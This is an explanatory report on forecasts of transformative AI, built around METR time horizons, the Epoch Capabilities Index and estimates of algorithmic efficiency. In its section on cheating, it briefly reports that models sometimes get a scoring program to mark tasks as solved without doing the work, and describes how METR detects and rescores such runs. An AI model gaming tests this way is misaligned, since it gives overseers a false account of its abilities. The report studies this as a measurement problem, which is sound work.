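# The causal models and evidence behind forecasts of transformative AI

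## What is being forecast, and how the causal argument runs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A system that packed a century of technological progress into a decade would qualify. For decades, only a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers considered when such AI might arrive and how abruptly. Economists, professional forecasters and AI companies now study these questions too. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, judged in November 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

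Most prominent forecasts share one mechanism. AI becomes good enough to help build better AI, the better AI helps more, and progress speeds up until it spreads beyond AI labs into science and the economy. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. A team of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR avoids the phrase in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) because writers use it differently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which almost all technologies do, and others only to one that improves itself with no human help.

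### Four claims that travel together

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes three claims common among people who work on AI safety. They expect that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task will quickly follow, and that these systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. Each claim is about direction as well as speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction and doubt the speed. This report puts another claim before these three, that AI will automate programming, because so many of the measurements concern it. Evidence for one of the four claims supports the next much less than it seems to.

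Programming is only a part of AI research. Researchers also choose which experiments to run, wait for chips to run them on, and work out why a training run went wrong. In the companies' own tests, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. AI can still speed up research without automating all of it. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, objected that the company's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before full automation.

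Automating AI research would also not be the same as building AI that outperforms experts at everything. The Long Game (2026) reports in *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* that Patel, a podcaster, predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In a passage the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Patel argues that AI research could progress fast because, as in mathematics, a machine can check the answers, so a model can practise thousands of times. If he is right, this strongly supports the second claim but only weakly supports the third, since much of what experts do is hard to check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is optimistic about speed but agrees that AI could automate a software engineer's job without its skill carrying over to work that nobody can easily verify, according to a paraphrase by the blogger Zvi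 Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Progress in AI research could still spill over into other fields. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any kind of work.

The last step, from capable AI to a changed economy, can also fail. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey is poor evidence about what the AI of the third claim would do, because those firms had nothing like it, but it does show that impressive test scores can coexist with flat output. The economy might also be transformed without a runaway in AI research. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of a company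 that aims to automate all work, told Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) that they find an intelligence explosion implausible but explosive economic growth likely. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion", when more power was one change among many, alongside new farming, transport, law and finance.

### Good's argument and the step it assumes

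The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than itself. That machine could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

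The outcome that Good called unquestionable depends on his undefended assumption that returns do not diminish. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by one unit, and each later machine manages only half the improvement of the one before. The gains are then 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the point with a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron gives rise to fewer than one new neutron on average. The first man-made critical pile, in 1942, reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Nobody knows the corresponding number for AI, and much of the modern dispute is an attempt to estimate it.

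The argument also doesn't establish how long each generation takes. *Technological Singularity*, by the novelist Vernor Vinge, quotes Good's view that it was "more probable than not" that the machine would exist within the twentieth century. Good was wrong about the date, but since the argument doesn't imply one, his error tells us little about the mechanism.

### The vocabulary

Three terms need explaining. A *time horizon* measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take skilled people, not how long the AI works. It also depends heavily on the success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025) reported a horizon for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Estimates of *uplift* depend on the question asked. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median gain of 3x in their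 speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. Cunningham and colleagues reserve *intelligence explosion* for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much stricter sense than most forecasters intend.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | An account of which inputs produce AI progress and how strongly, so that changing an input changes the forecast | Halve the growth in chip supply and the model gives a later date |
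| Training compute | The computation spent on training a model | The run that produces a chatbot, as against the chips that later answer its users |
| Experimental compute | The computation researchers spend on trials that are not the final training run | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, on an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite |
| Algorithmic efficiency | The inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability | Matching GPT-2, a model of 2019, took 700 times less training time by 2026: a 700-fold gain |
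| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency | Triple both and effective compute rises ninefold |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% | A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | One score per model, combined from many benchmarks (standard tests) | Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 |
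| AECI | Anthropic's version of the ECI | METR used it to follow progress across Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| Elasticity | The percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input | If 1% more chips yield 0.4% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.4 |
| Uplift | How many times more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it | Two finished analyses a day in place of one: 2x |
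| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress that keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed | A company freezes hiring and chip purchases, and its models still improve at a rising rate |
| Intelligence explosion | A very fast rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI | Years of progress at today's pace within a few months |
| Automated coder | An AI that could replace the human programmers of a leading AI company | The company moves every programmer to other work and ships its next model on time |
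| Narrow and broad capabilities | Skill at improving AI algorithms and other checkable tasks, as against skill at economically valuable work in general | Making training code run faster; running a hospital ward |
| Bottleneck | An input that limits output however much the other inputs grow | A thousand AI researchers queue for the same chips |
| Superforecaster | A person with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments | One of those who, in a 2022 tournament, put odds on AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad |

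### The chain in five links

The modern argument is longer than Good's and easier to test because its inputs are explicit. Spending on compute and researchers raises effective compute, which makes AI more capable. More capable AI speeds up AI research and changes science and the economy.

Money has so far been plentiful. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in the part of 2026 for which he had data. But investors still fund most of the companies' spending, so this first link depends on expectations as much as on customers. The objection to this link is that funds, electricity or public consent will run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three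 months of 2026, and they raise the possibility that AI spending will outgrow the economy's ability to pay for it.

At the second link of the causal chain, chips raise training compute and researchers raise algorithmic efficiency. In the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. Their estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from a factor of 3 for pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, to a factor of 10 for the whole process. Even the lower efficiency figure implies 12 to 15 times more effective compute each year. Critics reply that the two factors may not be separable. Work by Gundlach and colleagues, which the economists take seriously, finds efficiency gains of 2.5x a year at the largest scale and 1.5x at small scale. If better algorithms help mainly in bigger training runs, a halt in compute growth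 would also stop much of the efficiency growth. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make the related argument, summarised by Smith on Noahpinion, that each further unit of progress has required more resources than the last.

The third link in the chain, from effective compute to capability, is the best measured. Across models, Cunningham and colleagues find a slope equivalent to roughly 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Doubts about this link concern the index, which is built from benchmarks. It can rise because models get better at the kind of task that makes a good benchmark, while their usefulness in an office rises more slowly or hardly at all.

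Sceptics mostly dispute the fourth link, where AI starts to do the work of AI researchers. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The technologist Ramez Naam argues, in Smith's summary, that AI can so far automate only short stretches of the research process, and that diminishing returns will make each gain in capability speed up research less than the one before. Others expect a bottleneck in experimental compute or in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing. The loop can sustain itself only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries.

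Slow adoption, regulation and the gap between narrow and broad capabilities matter at the fifth link. AI might advance quickly in mathematics and software but slowly in messier fields. Smith adds that firms tend to adopt a technology when it crosses a threshold of usefulness, so steady progress in AI could bring abrupt changes in one industry after another.

This chain has two feedback loops. Better AI directly raises algorithmic efficiency, so the fourth link feeds back into the second, and this loop needs no new factories. Revenue from AI pays for more chips, so the fifth link feeds back into the first, though more slowly. Even if a critic refutes the fourth link, AI would keep improving at the pace that funding and human researchers allow, which has been fast.

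### Where people stand

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is among those who expect an explosion within years. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* (2026) that after METR's November assessment, Kokotajlo's baseline put it in 2027. Noah Smith expects fast progress even without an explosion. He writes on Noahpinion that at the present steady rate AI will become superhuman in most domains in "a fairly small number of years", and that an explosion might be hard to distinguish from what is already happening. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whom Williams counts among the "responsible" sceptics, regards AI as a normal technology that will take decades to spread through the economy, however quickly the laboratories move.

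The remaining position is about what can be known rather than about speed. Its firmest holders say that nobody has a basis for a forecast of this kind, and that the published dates are speculation. Yudkowsky, who is not sceptical about an intelligence explosion, holds a limited form of this position. He thinks people can argue usefully about how large the returns on reinvested intelligence are, but that we probably cannot know when an explosion would happen. On that view, a forecaster could be right about the mechanism and still have no basis for naming a year.

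### The order of a check

A reader can assess a forecast by first identifying exactly what it claims, because automated programming by 2028 and a transformed economy by 2028 need different evidence. The next step is to extend the measured trend in capability to the forecast date and examine the inputs behind it, since the trend will hold only as long as money, chips and efficiency gains keep growing. Progress could also depart from the trend if AI speeds up its own development. Judging that possibility means asking whether this feedback loop could sustain itself, what the models that produce dates assume about it, and how much faster AI already makes the people who build it. The spread of AI through the economy needs separate evidence. So does the forecaster's reliability, and enough earlier predictions by both enthusiasts and sceptics have come due to compare their records before deciding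 how much weight to give the charge of speculation. Any remaining disagreement should come down to observations on which the two sides expect different results, preferably within a year or two.

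## Extending the measured trend in AI capability

Forecasts of automated programming and automated AI research usually begin by fitting a trend to past measurements. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models master a benchmark soon after it appears, and their scores can't be compared with scores on the harder benchmark that replaces it. METR's time-horizon series avoids this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on the same scale, based on how long they take a skilled person.

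### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names, and one 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another.

METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The AI model then attempts each task several times, with tools such as the ability to run code, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results:

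p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a person. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, with natural logarithms, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take people 12 minutes, so its 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

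The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A model with a two-hour horizon can consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

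### Current values and competing doubling times

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated more recent models on a larger set of 228 tasks. It put the first GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour, GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026). In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

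The doubling time depends on which models are included in the trend line and which tasks they attempted. METR's January figures, shown below, use models released up to late 2025.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time on the original 170 tasks | Doubling time on the enlarged set of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, reusing old estimates for models before GPT-4 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
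| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The change in tasks explains much of the difference between the last two columns. It lowered METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the enlarged task set an improvement but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity. The new estimates also cover only 14 models, so a single release can shift the line.

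People often quote a doubling time without saying which period it covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original plot, but that plot's headline figure was seven months. Four months is close to the 131-day doubling time that METR finds for models since 2023.

The choice makes a large difference to the forecast date. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 to a work month of 167 hours is a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. The last column below shows a harder target, a work year of 2,000 hours, which takes 7.4 doublings. That column also applies to a month-long task at 80% reliability, because Todd puts the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at one hour, and going from one hour to 167 takes the same number of doublings.

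| Doubling time | One work month at 50% success | One work year at 50%, or one work month at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

With the same model and target, the choice of window moves the first date by 13 months and the second by 26. The dates also depend on the uncertain starting point. At a four-month doubling time, starting at 5 hours puts the work month in October 2027, while starting at 66 hours puts it in July 2026. An error in the starting point shifts every later date by the same amount, but an error in the doubling time shifts more distant dates by more. Because the doubling time depends on the window, the choice of window largely determines the date for a target many doublings away.

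Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation in 2025 and estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one work month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. All three dates in the table are earlier, even the one based on the slowest doubling time, because horizons grew faster than the long-run trend after they wrote. The slowest doubling time gives a date inside their range only if Opus 4.6's true horizon was near the bottom of its interval.

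### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a cross-check

Time horizons come from one organisation and mostly from programming tasks, so it helps to have a second series, the ECI, which draws on 37 benchmarks by Todd's count. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the statistics for a smaller index of mathematics benchmarks. In that index, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is σ(a × (θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The procedure estimates all three from the models' results, so it doesn't require timing people. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

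This also reduces the problem of saturation. If some models have middling scores on both an old benchmark and a harder new one, their results link the two, and the series can continue after the newest models master the old one. This requires someone to write harder benchmarks in time.

The public index has risen steadily since its growth sped up in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated from data up to December 2025 that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is almost exactly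 METR's figure for models since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's own sample of models and both measures draw heavily on mathematics and code.

An ECI point has no natural size either. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but a step from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. If so, "AI is accelerating" is a claim about a particular measure. A forecast can still use that measure if its target is a point on the same scale, such as a work month of programming.

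### Has progress accelerated?

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether a single straight line still described progress since 2023. It used the ECI, its mathematics index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure it compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

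A curve with more parameters can fit the data it was built from more closely, so Epoch tested each curve on later data. It fitted the curve to the earliest models, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated. On three of the four measures, a single straight line did clearly worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. A pair of straight lines did best across those three, with one line for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

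WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models on WeirdML get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not specially trained them for these conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

Epoch's result is a good reason to give less weight to the 196-day doubling time, at least for programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. It is weaker support for forecasting that the rate will keep rising. Two straight lines imply one change of pace followed by steady progress, and a switch to a new kind of training may not happen again. But several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch could not estimate the rate of growth precisely. Its public data also exclude later progress inside companies, such as the faster rise in Anthropic's internal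 index after October 2025.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from how time horizons are measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through this easier range between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 40 minutes, in December 2024. Both of METR's shorter windows include this period.

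The easy stretch can't account for everything, however. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 102 days, and all of that growth happened above 30 minutes. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon were at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be about 147 days, still well below 196 days.

### When the tasks run out

Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. When a model completes nearly every task in the test, many different horizons fit its results about equally well, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and the rest had estimated lengths. The longest task takes 30 hours, so anyone who extends the trend line to a work month assumes it holds for tasks more than five times as long as any in the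 set.

Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the test looks exhausted only because METR's headline figure requires 50% success, and that it has plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, where Naam gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks. Todd had earlier inferred about 6 hours from Anthropic's index, which would have meant six months of progress in two months, and he named the result as a key sign to watch. Naam's lower figure weakens the case that Mythos marked a sudden acceleration.

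In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has also tried measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). It tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Results in dollars don't hit a ceiling as quickly as pass rates do, but these results come from a single contest, which is a narrow basis for a trend.

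Extrapolation can also underestimate progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a separate series, which measures time horizons on tasks that a model completes without writing out its intermediate reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers made a median prediction that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. It also came close to the ceiling of their tasks, so they give a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is ahead of the forecast for 2028.

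### Human times, cheating and reliability

Errors in the human times affect every horizon. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. This answers much of Witkin's objection as it applies to the trend. The slope could still be biased if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

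Cheating can distort the estimates more. A model sometimes gets the scoring program to record a success without having done the work, for example by exploiting an error in the test. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find such runs, then decides how to score them. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored these runs. METR did not consider either figure robust. The set has so few long tasks that rescoring a handful of runs can extend the fitted curve far beyond the longest task. Forecasters should therefore check how METR treated cheating before using any recent estimate as a starting point.

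The measured gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons has also widened. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but had almost the same doubling time (204 days against 207), so the choice of threshold seemed to affect the length of the horizon but not its growth rate. In the first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, the two horizons differ by a factor of almost 11, and in those for Opus 4.6 by at least 12. The wider gap may be noise at the top of the range. If it is not, the 50% horizon has grown faster than the length of tasks that models complete reliably. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but it can't measure a 99% horizon without many more tasks, most of them very short. A 50% success rate is good enough when a quick test catches failures and the model can try again, but it is much less useful when someone has to spend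 a day finding out that the work is wrong.

### Exponential or faster?

All the dates so far assume a constant doubling time. Todd reports that many people expect the doubling time to shorten, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader replied under his post that people don't develop this way, because a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to direct a million-line project over several years.

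*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers a statistical version of the argument. Like models, people fail more often as tasks get longer. If a model's success rate falls no faster with task length than people's does, there may be no length at which people overtake it, and a horizon measured against human performance could become infinite at a finite date. The evidence is noisy, and the trend across companies became statistically significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added. The author thinks it wiser to extrapolate the horizon itself than the slope of the success curve.

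METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Faster-than-exponential curves are similarly sensitive, since a few noisy points near the top of the test's range can change whether such a curve or an exponential fits better. A forecast that assumes faster-than-exponential growth therefore needs a causal argument as well as a good fit.

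### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks come with full instructions, and a program can mark the results. They don't require negotiating with colleagues or adapting to a goal that changes partway through. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas Second Thoughts, citing the same study, gives 9 to 15 for writing a good research paper. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on the cleaner ones, but improved at a similar rate on both.

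Other fields provide some support for the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less robust data. It found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons. These results weaken the objection that the trend exists only in software, but tasks that need judgment remain a problem. For its November update, METR had models design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review article.

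In the sharpest comparison with real work, Naam estimates that at 80% success, AI handles research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that the horizons implied by the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this gap was predictable. When Kwa and colleagues gave METR's maintenance work to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who knew the code. METR's test times come from people who are similarly unfamiliar with the work, so an "eight-hour" test task might take an experienced employee an hour or less. That would leave a gap of roughly two to seven times at OpenAI, which could plausibly be because real work is messier than the test tasks.

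Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmarks imply, but how fast they are growing depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. At 80% success, Naam finds much slower growth from June to October. Forecasts in which AI runs research unsupervised depend on the slower trend, while those in which people keep checking the work can use the faster one.

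## Checking whether the inputs behind the trend can keep growing

A trend in AI capability continues only while its causes do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three: compute, algorithms and data. With more compute, developers can train larger models on more data and let the finished models work longer on each problem. Better algorithms get more capability out of each computation and sometimes make new abilities possible. Better data gives models more useful examples to learn from.

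*From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5x, and algorithmic efficiency grows about 3x. Together, these raise effective compute about 11-fold a year. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors continued, effective compute would grow only 4.5x a year. That lower figure depends on algorithms improving equally fast whether or not compute grows, which several researchers now doubt.

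### Efficiency as what compute does not explain

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the part of the improvement between models that extra compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues liken this to how economists measure technological progress, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The estimate therefore also includes the effects of everything else that changed, such as better data, and any error in the compute figures.

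Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, describes two ways to measure how fast software efficiency is growing. The simpler is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute any model needs to reach it. With so few models to compare, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The other way is to fit an equation linking capability, compute and release date to many models at once. This usually requires assuming that all developers have equally good software on any given date. Ho accepts that the assumption is false, and that efficiency might be growing as much as nine times more slowly than one of his papers estimated.

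Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by fitting such an equation to models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which people usually round to a gain of 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with a halving every 9 months in image classification, so the pace isn't unique to language models.

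Later estimates also capture some of the gains from post-training, the stage that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions or reason at length. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizons. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) use small models trained for each study instead of published ones.

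| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Equation fitted to 231 models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x | Equation fitted to benchmark scores |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Mostly pretraining | 10x | 2x to 400x | Newer models that match older ones with less compute |
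| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3.5x | 2x to 37x | Growth in time horizons that compute leaves unexplained |
| Ho's best guess, in the Epoch AI post | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x | Judgement based on earlier estimates |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining | 2.1x | None given | Small experiments extrapolated to the compute of 2023 |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x | Old and new methods trained on old and new data |

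The lower figures come mainly from the experiments, which exclude post-training and cover only the innovations each group chose to test. The higher ones include more of what developers do, but rely on uncertain compute figures and on benchmarks that developers try to do well on. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year."

The choice still matters for a forecast. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year. On a logarithmic scale, it then accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute if efficiency grows 3x a year, but only 38% if efficiency grows 10x. A forecaster who accepts the 10x figure should therefore expect a chip shortage to slow that growth less, as long as efficiency would keep improving without the additional chips.

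### When better algorithms need more compute

Some algorithms save a larger fraction of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small run and cuts the compute needed for a run a thousand times larger by 99%. As developers move from small runs to large ones, measured efficiency rises from 2x to 100x, even if nobody invents anything else. An analyst who assumes that savings are the same at every size would mistake this rise for a steady stream of new ideas.

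Gundlach and colleagues argue that this describes much of the recent past. They first removed modern components from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components changed the compute needed by less than 2x each. Compared with an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, all the tested changes together gave a gain of 7.9x, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

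They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8x at an easy target to 29x at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of a notable model in 2023, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352x gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, gave another 3.7x. These two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of a total gain of 3,360x since 2012. The equation that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted gives 22,000x for the same period.

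The study extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic unit of computation) to an estimate for 2023 at about 10²² FLOP. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. That method has driven much recent progress. But the study could be understating the role of scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Two other studies put that gain at 7x and 20x in large runs, and found that it keeps growing with compute.

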